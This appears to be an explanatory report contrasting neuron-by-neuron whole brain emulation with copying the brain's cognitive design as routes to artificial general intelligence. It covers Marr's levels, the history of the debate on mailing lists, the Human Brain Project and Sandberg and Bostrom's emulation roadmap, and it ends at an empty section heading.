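# Copying the human brain neuron by neuron or copying its cognitive design: two routes to artificial general intelligence

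## What is the difference between copying the brain's neurons and copying its design?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The human brain already does all of them, so one way to build AGI is to copy the brain. People who favour this approach disagree about what to copy. Some would reproduce the brain's cells and their connections in software and let intelligent behaviour follow. Others would work out how the brain is organised as a thinking system (what kinds of memory it has, how it learns, how it decides what to do next) and then write software with the same organisation, without simulating the cells.

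A *neural-level copy* is a software model that reproduces a brain's neurons and their connections one by one. It is a *whole brain emulation* if it covers the entire brain accurately enough to behave as that brain would. A *cognitive-level copy* reimplements the brain's functional design without reproducing its cells. The blog post *Reducing AGI complexity* (2007) proposes observing the high-level patterns in the brain, then implementing them on top of a low-level design that engineers made themselves and can understand.

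To illustrate the difference, suppose two teams must reproduce an old pocket calculator that came without a manual. The wiring team opens the case and copies every wire and gate (a tiny circuit that turns one or more on/off signals into another). The arithmetic team presses some keys without opening the case, sees that the machine does sums, and writes a program from the rules of arithmetic. Both teams may produce a working calculator, but only the arithmetic team could explain why it works.

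### What the neural-level copier copies

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own signal along a branching fibre called the axon. It passes this signal to other neurons at specialised sites called synapses. Jain and Lichtman (2026) note that many neurons connect to thousands of others, often far away. A connectome is a complete map of the neurons and synapses in a nervous system.

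The human connectome would be enormous. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of neurons at about 86 billion. Some 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which takes up a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Estimates of the number of synapses in the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The most precise estimate is 164 trillion, give or take 17%, for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. That is roughly ten thousand synapses for each cortical neuron. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and when the report appeared people had fully checked the tracing of 104 neurons.

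Even a complete connectome would not be a working copy of the brain. A wiring diagram of the calculator shows the wiring team which gate feeds which, but the team must still find out what each kind of gate does with its inputs. The essay *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* distinguishes scanning (reading out which neurons connect and how strongly) from functionalization (turning that readout into parts that behave like the originals). Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on emulation, complained in the 2014 MIRI interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* that early planning had concentrated on gathering structural data and had not directly addressed this "black box" problem.

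So a neural-level copier needs to know a good deal about how the brain's parts behave. A *blind* copy is a neural-level copy made without knowing what those parts contribute to thought. In the calculator, a member of the wiring team can report that a certain gate switches on only when both of its inputs are on. The team can build the machine without knowing the gate's role in arithmetic, which is to detect when a column of digits has reached ten.

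The attraction of copying neurons is that it doesn't require understanding how the brain works. LessWrong's wiki entry *Whole Brain Emulation* records that some people regard emulation as an easy way to machine intelligence because it needs nothing new except much faster processors and much finer scans. But as a reader commenting on Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* (2013) wrote, "When you don't understand something, you need to copy more detail." A team copying a calculator's wiring without knowing whether the colour of the insulation matters has to copy the colour too. That adds little work in a calculator, but in a brain the details that might matter include glia (non-neuronal cells), hormones, the chemicals that adjust whole populations of neurons at once, and the diffusion of molecules between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues regard it as an open, strictly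 empirical question which of these an accurate copy needs.

They also distinguish emulation from simulation, following the roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. On the accompanying website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the same group says that an emulation must at least include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish cell types, and run at the timescale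 on which neurons fire.

A cognitive-level copy fails that test because it is designed without neurons. It is still more than an imitation of outputs, because its builders claim to have reproduced the brain's internal organisation.

People often discuss emulation as "uploading" and ask whether a person would survive having their brain scanned and run on a computer. Survival is a harder standard to meet than being an AGI, because a copy could reason, learn and hold a job without being the same person as the donor or resembling any particular person. Only the AGI question matters here, and Zanichelli and colleagues also leave aside consciousness and the preservation of personality.

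### Marr's three levels

The standard vocabulary for this distinction comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who developed it after being disappointed by how little the study of neurons explained. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum as a memory for learned movements, in which each of its 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, admitted that even if the theory was right, it did not tell anyone how to program a mechanical arm. Similarly, physiologists had recorded cells in the visual system that respond to the sight of a hand, but nobody could yet program a hand detector.

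He argued that an account of the problem the cells were solving was missing. He proposed that to understand an information-processing device completely, one must understand it at three levels. He illustrated them with a cash register, but a calculator works just as well.

The *computational theory* covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derives this from what shoppers would regard as fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should bring the total back to zero. Marr says that only addition meets these conditions.

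The *representation and algorithm* cover how the device does it. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as 100101 in binary or as XXXVII, and each notation makes some operations easy and others hard. With decimal digits, the device can use the algorithm children learn, which is to add the rightmost column, carry if the sum exceeds nine, and move left. Marr says that pocket calculators mostly work directly in decimal, while general-purpose computers convert to binary and back.

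The *hardware implementation* is the physical system that carries out the algorithm. A child adding numbers with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the transistors in a cash register. Marr's favourite example is a machine that plays perfect tic-tac-toe and is built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a theory at one level can be realised in several ways at the level below, a principle usually called multiple realizability.

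The levels constrain each other only loosely, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to copy a device. The wiring team copies the hardware and so copies the algorithm too, without ever learning what it is. The arithmetic team starts from the computational theory and must pick an algorithm, which may not be the original one. Usually nobody will notice the difference, but two devices that both "do addition" can give different answers. A program that stores fractions in binary, as most computers do, adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets a number very slightly above 0.3, while a decimal calculator gets exactly 0.3.

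Marr thought that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. He was writing about understanding, which someone who copies neurons blindly proposes to do without, so his comparison isn't quite an argument against neural-level copying. A sufficiently exact replica of a bird might fly even if its maker had never heard of aerodynamics. But the makers of a finished brain copy would still be about as ignorant of how the brain works as before. An essay in The New Atlantis similarly argues that a low-level simulation of a complex system, such as the brain, is just as hard to understand as the system itself.

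### A scale of possible copies

There are many levels of detail between an atom-by-atom replica of the brain and a program written from a theory of mind. The table lists five of them, from the most detailed to the most abstract.

| Level | What the copy reproduces | What the copier must know | Counterpart in the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Proteins, ion channels and chemical signals in and around cells | How each kind of molecule behaves | The silicon inside each transistor |
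| Neurons | Every neuron and synapse | How each kind of neuron and synapse responds to its inputs | Every gate and wire |
| Circuits | The input and output of small groups of neurons | What each group does to its signals | The block of gates that adds one column |
| Learning algorithms | The rules by which the brain changes with experience | Those rules, and the state from which learning starts | The column-and-carry procedure (a loose match, since a calculator learns nothing) |
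| Cognitive architecture | A fixed set of memories, processes and learning rules | How the mind divides up its work | Keypad, number store, adder and display, and the order in which they act |

Neural-level copies belong in the top two rows and cognitive-level copies in the bottom two. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap divides the more detailed levels more finely. ACT-R, a long-running computer model of human thinking, is a well-known example of a cognitive-level copy.

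The table lists the levels in a single column for convenience. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) warn that "level" has several meanings, and that levels of organisation, where larger things are made of smaller ones, differ from Marr's levels of analysis. Molecules, neurons and circuits are related as parts and wholes, whereas a learning algorithm is a description of what circuits do. Somewhere around the third row, the question therefore changes from how big a piece to copy to what that piece does. Cognitive architecture also fits Marr's scheme awkwardly, and the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Levelling the Field* treats it as a fourth level, distinct from both algorithm and implementation.

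Proposals range from copying the brain closely to borrowing loosely from it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes copying the brain "to various degrees". Very close copying gives an emulation, while borrowing a few key insights might give an AI quite unlike a human. One commenter on the summary saw a continuum, along which better understanding of the brain would gradually reduce the computing power an emulation needs. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) uses the term "neuromorphic AGI" for the middle of the range, where systems are based loosely on the principles of the human brain. Steven Byrnes, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, accepts that explaining everything the brain does at Marr's implementation level may be out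 of reach for the foreseeable future, even for a worm, but denies that this makes brain-inspired AGI hard.

### A fault in each calculator

The two kinds of copy differ most when something goes wrong. The two calculator teams need different knowledge for debugging, which means finding and correcting the cause when a system does not behave as intended.

Suppose the original calculator stores each decimal digit as four on/off signals worth 8, 4, 2 and 1. After adding a column, it has to detect whether the sum is at least 10 so that it can carry. One gate switches on when the 8 and the 4 are both on, which detects sums from 12 to 15. A second gate switches on when the 8 and the 2 are both on, which detects 10 and 11. An extra signal detects sums of 16 and above. Now suppose the wiring team mistakenly connects the second gate to the 8 and the 4. The copy still adds 7 and 6 correctly, and 9 and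 9, but it fails on 5 and 5. Of the hundred possible pairs of single digits, it gets the 17 that add up to 10 or 11 wrong.

If the original still works, the team can find this slip without knowing any arithmetic. It enters 5 + 5 on both machines and compares the signals at each gate in turn until it finds the first difference. If the original is gone, the team can check the copy against its drawings. But if the slip is in the drawings, the copy will match them, and the team won't find the slip until somebody works out that this cluster of gates exists to detect ten or more. Brain copiers may well face this last problem, because mapping a connectome destroys the brain. They would have to rely on recordings made during life, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that in humans a state-of-the-art probe picks up at most about a hundred individual neurons at a time.

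The arithmetic team makes a different sort of mistake. The original has an eight-digit display and shows an error sign if an answer is too long. The team forgot that rule, so when its program adds 1 to 99,999,999, it drops the ninth digit and displays zero. Measuring signals would not help, because every line of the program does what its author intended. The team needs to understand the task and its own design, and it understands both. The errors appear only when an answer needs a ninth digit, anyone who understands carrying can see that the program has no place to store the last carry, and the repair takes a line or two.

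Finding the omission before a user does is harder. Marr's conditions for addition don't cover running out of digits, so a team that worked only from them would have no reason to think of it. Marr advises telling algorithms apart by pushing them to their limits, where different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways. The arithmetic team could feed huge numbers to both machines and compare the results. Its task is also much easier because the theory of addition is complete and short, which leaves only the quirks of one small machine to discover. Nobody has a complete theory of general intelligence, and a team building a cognitive-level copy of the brain could not tell from its own design how many rules it had left out.

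## How did the two proposals arise, and who backed which?

Many of the first people who wanted to copy brains neuron by neuron did so to outlive their bodies rather than to build AGI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the best known of them. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) wrote that readers could treat his proposals as thought experiments, but that he considered them real and highly desirable possibilities.

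Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) describes how an upload might go. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, measures a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program meant to behave as that layer does. The patient presses a button that puts the program in the tissue's place. If anything feels different, the surgeon adjusts the program. Once the patient can't tell the two apart, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. The surgeon doesn't need to know what each layer contributes to thought, only whether the patient notices a difference.

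Uploaders kept this aim for decades. Randal Koene's *Feasible Mind Uploading* (2014) acknowledges that uploading shares many requirements with AI, but says its objective is to make individual human minds independent of any single substrate (the material a mind runs on). A cognitive-level copy is of little use for that goal, because a new mind with a human-like design would not be any particular person. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about goals, and no engineering result could have settled that part of the disagreement.

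### The Extropians list, 1998 to 2002

The Extropians were futurists who hoped technology would free people from ageing and other biological limits. Their mailing list included many uploaders, as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young programmer who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) predicted that the first people with technologically enhanced brains would create AIs, "since it's easier to design a new mind than untangle an evolved one."

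Another member, Joe Jenkins, asked whether "design" meant breeding a mind with genetic algorithms, programs that make random variations and keep the best. Yudkowsky said no, explaining that somebody would have to think until he understood what the brain does and how, and then deliberately program it into a computer. His "new mind" was therefore close to what this report calls a cognitive-level copy.

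The slogan is a weaker objection to blind copying than it sounds, because someone who copies the wiring unchanged doesn't have to understand it. Yudkowsky was thinking of people who wanted to make basic improvements to an evolved mind, which they would have to understand first. He objected to uploading because he thought it required nanotechnology so advanced that somebody would have used it long before to reduce the Earth to "a boiling puddle of goo". Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap avoided this problem by concentrating on slicing and scanning preserved brains, which doesn't need such nanotechnology.

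The list returned to the subject in July 1999, when Paul Hughes argued that, until somebody proved otherwise, people should assume a human-level AI would have to be as complex as the human brain. One participant in the thread thought that someone copying the brain would in principle need only its full structural data and a very accurate force field, a formula for the forces between its atoms. The participant considered this impractical but said it would work, "with very little code at that". The program could be short because nearly all the brain's intricacy would be in the data, and writing it would require almost no understanding of how the brain works.

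In *Re: Neurons vs. Transistors*, Yudkowsky (1999) rejected Hughes's premise. He argued that much of the brain's complexity is unnecessary, and that evolution can't remove it because no series of small improvements leads from the present design to a simpler one. If he was right, a designer could leave out the useless parts, which someone copying the brain without understanding it would have to reproduce.

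Yudkowsky was just as impatient with researchers who built artificial neural networks. In *Re: Near-Term Futility of AI Research*, a post from April 1999, he complained that they based their whole field on using the same neurons as people. He wrote that this wasn't even true, and that they might as well have pointed out that they used the same atoms. He admitted that most of his own design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, came directly from introspection. Introspection is a weak basis for copying human cognition, since people can observe very little of how their own thinking works. Neural network research later produced the leading AI systems of the 2020s.

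By 2002 the members were arguing about whether AI developers needed to study the brain. Colin Hales compared doing so to debugging a word processor by looking at the computer's silicon. Molloy (2002), in *Re: rambling question on AI*, replied that developing AI without cognitive neuroscience was like trying to repair brain damage by correcting bad grammar. He thought engineers had to know what kind of computer the brain is before choosing a program for it, and said that Unix software doesn't work very well on Apple computers, though Apple had released a Unix-based operating system the year before.

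### A British plan to work at both levels

A group of researchers in Britain thought neither level would be enough. The UK Computing Research Committee was collecting "grand challenges", long-term problems for the whole field, and Mike Denham of the University of Plymouth drafted the fifth in January 2003. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, took over and expanded the draft after meetings in early 2004.

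In *The Architecture of Brain and Mind*, Sloman described the ultimate goal as a robot whose artificial brain consisted of simulated low-level brain components. He didn't expect anyone to build it in the foreseeable future, but he thought that in 15 to 20 years researchers could build a robot that ran on more abstract models of brain functions. Other working models, developed in parallel, would show that brain-like mechanisms could carry out those functions. The robot would be what this report calls a cognitive-level copy, with neural-level evidence that a brain could have its design.

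One possible target was a robot with some of the general intelligence of a young child. It would find its way around a typical home, fill and boil a kettle, and carry a tray of tea upstairs. Sloman also wanted it to know what it was doing and why, and to be able to discuss alternatives.

He saw little value in blind copying, and compared the hope of making a thinking machine by replicating mechanisms without understanding them to old golem stories. He added that people already regularly made new thinking machines they didn't understand, presumably meaning children. Even a successful blind copy would therefore not advance his project's main aim, which was to explain how minds work. The objection is much weaker for someone who only wants a working AGI.

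Sloman's case against relying on neuroscience alone applies to both groups. Brain scans can show *where* something happens, but not *how*. The same sequence of operations in a computer's processor may add two numbers in one program and do something different in another. He also doubted that people working up from the smallest components would arrive at the right concepts for describing the whole. Engineers understand computers in layers, with applications running on operating systems and operating systems running on chips. Sloman thought these ideas might have taken much longer to develop if an alien culture had supplied the machines and people could only observe and experiment on them.

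The layers also bear on Molloy's argument that the processor dictates the software. Sloman pointed out that the same PC can run Windows or Linux, and that on some computers a technician can replace a memory module or power supply with one of a different design while the software keeps running. Hardware therefore leaves program designers a lot of freedom. But he thought the separation might be less clean in a brain-like robot, where the timing of low-level sensors could affect high-level control. He also criticised existing cognitive models for typically assuming a layer of software machinery without explaining how a brain could provide it. He still thought work on models such as ACT-R was worthwhile, because researchers can learn from what the models can't do what a better theory has to explain.

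Sloman presented the plan in Newcastle in March 2004, and his slides list revised versions for a seminar in Edinburgh that November and a European Commission meeting in Luxembourg in October 2005. The twenty years ended in 2024 without a robot that joined the two levels as he had hoped. This is weak evidence about whether the combination could work, because Sloman had warned that the project had no definite endpoint and had likened it to curing cancer.

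### The SL4 list, 2005 to 2007

The argument continued on SL4, a mailing list about the prospects and dangers of superhuman AI. In October 2005, people on the list who wanted to design a mind disagreed about how to do it. Richard Loosemore complained that AI researchers had noticed certain high-level reasoning mechanisms in people and assumed that a thinking system could be built on them. Michael Wilson had already answered, in a post earlier that day, that at least a third of the AI books on his shelf made the same point.

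Loosemore, who believed that a mind's overall behaviour could not be derived from the rules of its parts, wanted software for comparing 100 designs of cognitive systems a week. Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, doubted that anyone could produce that many designs unless they were very simple or very similar. Wilson preferred designs that engineers could verify formally, and expected these to resemble ordinary software more than living things. He argued that they would also make better use of existing computers, which engineers had built for formal software rather than organic simulations. Loosemore's experiments and Wilson's proofs were rival ways to pursue the cognitive-design route, and neither involved copying neurons.

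Some AGI researchers borrowed from the mind more deliberately. *Mixing Cognitive Science Concepts with Computer Science Algorithms and Data Structures* argues that the mind and brain offer valuable clues about how to make AGI work with limited computing power. But because neuroscience is incomplete, it proposes matching AI to human cognition only at the level of Marr's computational theory, which covers what the system does and why. It takes no position on how directly the brain's network gives rise to its representations and algorithms. This approach copies the mind more loosely than ACT-R, whose builders make claims about the mind's mechanisms.

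Emulation came up on SL4 in November 2007, in an exchange between Adam Safron and Stathis Papaioannou. Safron observed that neuroscientists had detailed models of basic perception, some down to individual neurons, but nothing comparable for "executive functions" such as planning. He thought this was partly because early perceptual areas map the outside world in a fairly orderly way, whereas processing in the frontal lobe may be more idiosyncratic. He accepted that someone might emulate the brain anyway, but insisted that "Emulation isn't understanding."

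Papaioannou said an emulation must calculate all the signals leaving a volume of brain tissue from all the signals entering it. A model that could do this for the whole brain could hold a conversation, because it could calculate the signals the brain would send to the vocal apparatus in response to any input along the auditory nerve. He thought the model would need detail down to at least the molecular level, so he found it hard to imagine anyone building it before they had understood and copied the higher cognitive functions. It would be like building a flying machine by emulating a bird's wings, muscles, circulation and nerves before anyone could make an ornithopter (a model that flaps its wings) powered by a rubber band.

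Safron (2007), in *Re: answers I'd like, part 2*, disagreed on both points. He wrote that a model based on the functional connections between neurons probably wouldn't need molecular detail, and that its builders wouldn't need to know how neurons produce thought. He still doubted that emulation was a good way to reach superhuman intelligence, partly because the result might be insane and partly because nobody would know how to improve it, except by running it faster. Neither he nor Papaioannou had experimental evidence, and they reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Papaioannou expected the cognitive-level copy first because he thought blind copying demanded too much detail.

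Safron ended with a scheme much like Moravec's, in which tiny robots would measure every brain cell and replace it with an equivalent synthetic part. He conceded that an AGI might already have found a better way by the time anyone could do this.

### Who first drew the distinction?

The contrast between blind copying and copying the design has no clear inventor. Yudkowsky's 1998 remark contains half of it, and Sloman's golems much of the other half. On 7 December 2007, three weeks after the SL4 exchange, the blog post *Reducing AGI complexity* presented the choice as advice, with the subtitle "copy only high level brain design". The blogger credits Loosemore with explaining why it is almost impossible to describe in detail how the brain works, and repeats Loosemore's example of a network of computers, each running a very simple program and exchanging messages with about ten neighbours.

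Loosemore distrusted both the available accounts of cognitive design and attempts to tie them to neurons. On an AGI mailing list, Loosemore (2008) asked what neurons were supposed to represent if their signals encoded probabilities. He also quoted a passage in which the ideas of cognitive psychology are described as "metaphor-like" and not to be taken literally, least of all by someone hoping to find them in the brain with a scanner. This should worry anyone who wants to copy the brain's cognitive design, because it implies that psychologists had not yet worked out what that design was. In a later online comment, Loosemore referred a critic to his published papers of 2007 and 2011.

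In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap that became the standard statement of the neural-level approach. They wrote that a brain could be emulated without understanding the whole system, given the local rules that change its state from moment to moment and a database of the necessary low-level information.

### What AI researchers expected

Until 2012, the evidence about who backed which proposal consisted of people's posts and manifestos. In 2012 and 2013, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups of researchers which research approaches might contribute the most to "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could choose more than one approach from a list.

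According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of participants at AGI conferences selected whole brain emulation, compared with 0% among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The groups otherwise gave very similar answers, so the difference can't simply be due to AGI enthusiasts selecting more options overall.

Both samples were small. Müller and Bostrom approached 111 people at two linked meetings in Oxford in December 2012, and 72 of them made up the conference group. In 2013, 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied. If five of those 100 had favoured emulation, a random sample of 29 would have missed all five about one time in six, and this sample was self-selected rather than random. Still, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap in support for emulation, which was 0 of 29 among the cited authors and roughly 33 of 72 in the conference group.

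The venue may explain some of it. Bostrom worked in Oxford and had written the roadmap there with Sandberg, so people who travelled to an AGI meeting in that city had probably heard more about emulation than most AI researchers. Respondents could also tick both emulation and a cognitive approach, so the survey doesn't divide them into two camps. It shows that emulation was a respectable option among people who called their subject AGI, but had almost no support among the field's most cited authors who replied. It can't show which group was right. Highly cited authors knew a great deal about AI algorithms, but few of them were experts on scanning brains.

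In June 2013 a doubter outside the survey, a Lifeboat Foundation blog reader signing as VCM, made a simpler point. VCM accepted that emulation would be the easier route if it worked without much understanding, but said no one had done it for even the smallest brain.

### The Human Brain Project

The dispute reached its largest audience when governments began funding simulations. Henry Markram directed the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was building detailed computer models of pieces of rodent cortex. In 2009 he told a conference in Oxford that an artificial human brain could be built within a decade. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, reported the forecast but noted that what would count as a "human brain" was debatable. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project under Markram's leadership, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years.

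The project's first phase included a subproject on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, memory and decisions. In 2014 the leaders submitted a plan for the next phase that removed this subproject from the core. More than 150 neuroscientists responded in July with an open letter to the European Commission, and hundreds more signed later. They objected to the project's narrow scope and its management, asked for an independent review, and threatened a boycott if the Commission didn't act. The leaders replied that they were building computing infrastructure for neuroscience, and that cognitive research could join through separately funded partner projects.

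Both sides agreed to mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany. His committee reported in March 2015 and largely supported the critics. It recommended returning cognitive and systems neuroscience to the project's core and reforming its management. The project's board dissolved the three-man executive committee that included Markram.

The dispute was about how much of the brain's function scientists should understand before spending so much on simulating it. Many of the critics studied neurons themselves, and they had not proposed copying the brain's cognitive design instead. The mediators judged the research plan and its management, so their report does not show that copying the brain without understanding it fails. But the report did end the best-funded attempt to pursue the neural-level approach with little role for cognitive research.

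Another criticism came that summer from people who mapped connectomes. The blog post *Reconstructing a brain* (2015) quotes a paper in the journal *Cell* that casts doubt on "a central premise" of the Human Brain Project. The premise was that the overlap between some neurons' axons and other neurons' dendrites (the branches that receive signals) explains which neurons connect. If that were so, modellers could generate realistic wiring from the shapes and positions of cells, without tracing each connection. The researchers behind the paper had traced every connection in a tiny piece of mouse cortex and found that overlap was a poor predictor, so a faithful neural-level copy would require tracing the connections.

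The project ended in September 2023 after spending roughly €600 million. It produced brain atlases, simulation software and a shared digital platform called EBRAINS, but no simulated human brain.

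## Could a brain be copied neuron by neuron without being understood?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a brain could be copied without being understood, and that this would be easier than designing a mind. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he compares emulation with "ordinary AI", his term for the other usual ways of writing intelligent software. Both routes require engineers to understand something well enough to build a working replacement for it. Developers of ordinary AI have to replace the whole brain, so they need algorithms for nearly everything useful that it does, while developers of emulations only have to replace brain cells.

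A model of a brain cell only has to reproduce how the cell responds to signals, so it can leave out most of the machinery that serves other purposes, such as reproduction and defence. Emulation also requires detailed scans and fast computers, but Hanson points out that simple cells would reduce both needs. The main question is therefore whether the best model that can replace brain cells is simpler than the best model that can replace a whole brain.

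A brain can't be simpler than its own cells, but somebody might discover a much simpler way of being intelligent than the one evolution found, while every attempt to simplify neurons failed. Hanson doubts this because people do a very wide range of tasks, and a system that does all of them may have to be complicated even if each task is easy. Also, cells seem to do something quite simple in the parts of the brain that researchers have managed to emulate, which handle the first stages of sight and hearing.

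Those parts are easier to model than most of the brain. Researchers know what enters the eye and roughly what the first layers of cells do with it, but they know far less about what a cell in the frontal lobe contributes. A model of a cell type is also only a formula with unknown values, and copying a brain requires finding those values for billions of cells and perhaps hundreds of trillions of synapses. Hanson also assumes that AI developers have to find the algorithms themselves, but developers of today's neural networks use training to find them.

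The 2013 Lifeboat Foundation essay makes a similar argument for what it calls "Blind Replication". The essayist argued that copying is the easier task because the brain already exists, and an engineer needs to know how a machine works only in order to change it. The essayist accepted that the owner of a blind copy could not predict the effect of a modification, guarantee the copy's safety or claim intellectual property in it, and so thought a rich individual might try this before any company or government did. The essayist also thought that the supercomputers of the time were already fast enough, based on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 20 quadrillion calculations a second, and that "we need wait only for insights from neurobiology", although gaining those insights is most of the work.

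### From a preserved brain to a running copy

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap describes how a brain might be copied. Technicians would remove the brain, fix it chemically to preserve its fine structure, and perhaps stain it. Because most scanning methods can't handle large volumes, they would then cut the brain into pieces and scan each one. The cuts would have to be clean enough for software to match the severed branches on either side. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought a scan would need a resolution of 5 nanometres within each slice, with slices 50 nanometres thick.

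Next, software corrects distortions, fills in lost data and traces each cell through the stack of images. It identifies the synapses and cell types, estimates their properties, such as the strength of each synapse, and stores the results in a database. The emulation consists of this database and equations for how each kind of part behaves.

The emulation also needs a simulated or robotic body and an environment to use it in. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a body would take about 100 trillion operations a second and a convincing environment several hundred trillion, far fewer than simulating the brain itself. They warn that a new emulation might need time to learn to use its unfamiliar body.

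Copying a brain neuron by neuron does not require a theory of thought. Suppose the brain combines separate features into one concept by making groups of neurons fire in step. If real neurons do this because of their individual properties, accurately simulated neurons will do it too, even if the programmer has never heard of the effect. But Sandberg and Bostrom also write that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and they must know something about the brain's higher-level behaviour to test the emulation.

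Estimating how a cell behaves from images of dead tissue is the hardest step to do without understanding the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom made it a milestone to show that scans reveal all the relevant functional properties. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved challenge. Electron microscopes show very little of the receptors, ion channels and neurotransmitters that determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a cell fires. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore begin their procedure before the scan, with recordings of neurons in the living brain, ideally made while researchers switch selected cells on and off. Modellers would use some recordings to set the values in the model's equations and others to check the finished model.

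### How much detail would the copy need?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail. For most of them, they estimate the memory and speed needed to run a human brain in real time. They also forecast when a computer that fast would cost $1 million, using an optimistic trend for supercomputers and a cautious one for ordinary computers. Levels five to ten each include everything tracked at level four.

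| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Forecast year at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2. Brain regions | 100,000 regions and their connections | 0.00003 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 to 2023 |
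| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and each synapse's state | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene activity | 10 million | 10²⁶ | 2048 to 2093 |
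| 8. Protein complexes | The states of assembled proteins | 100 million | 10²⁷ | 2052 to 2100 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those assemblies sit in the cell | 1 billion | 10³⁰ | 2063 to 2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 310 trillion | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

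These figures are rough. For the spiking network, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per connection and 1,000 updates a second. The product is 10¹⁹ operations a second, ten times the total they give. They call their estimates debatable, but think a tenfold error would move the date by only about five years.

The optimistic forecast for that level has already failed. Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a human brain made of the simplest possible model neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI systems. A million dollars buys a few dozen. The GPUs would spend most of their time moving data, because memory and the links between chips are now tighter limits than raw speed. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of natural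 speed. They had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show individual cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

How far down the table a copier must go depends on whether the brain has scale separation, meaning that events below some level of detail can be summarised without changing behaviour at higher levels. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, whose beam physicists can simulate accurately without following the countless atoms that interact with light inside it. In a turbulent fluid, however, small swirls keep altering large ones, so a modeller can't leave the small ones out. If the brain has scale separation at the level of the synapse, a simple rule for how synapses strengthen and weaken could replace all the chemistry underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation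 is infeasible if there is no scale separation at any workable level.

They mention an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. This is a reason to doubt that averages over thousands of neurons would be enough, but it doesn't show how much detail a copy needs *inside* each neuron. On that question they had only an informal poll of the workshop participants. Most favoured levels 4 to 6, two hoped for something coarser, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. These were guesses by people already interested in emulation, and level 6 requires ten million times as much computing power as level 4.

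The roadmap also assumes that any uncomputable activity in the brain makes no difference to behaviour. It assumes that scientists can understand the smallest simulated parts well enough to model them, that engineers can build a computer to run the model, and that the brain and some parts of the body are enough to produce accurate behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation able to hold an ordinary human job would not depend on any strong metaphysical assumption.

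### What would the data cost?

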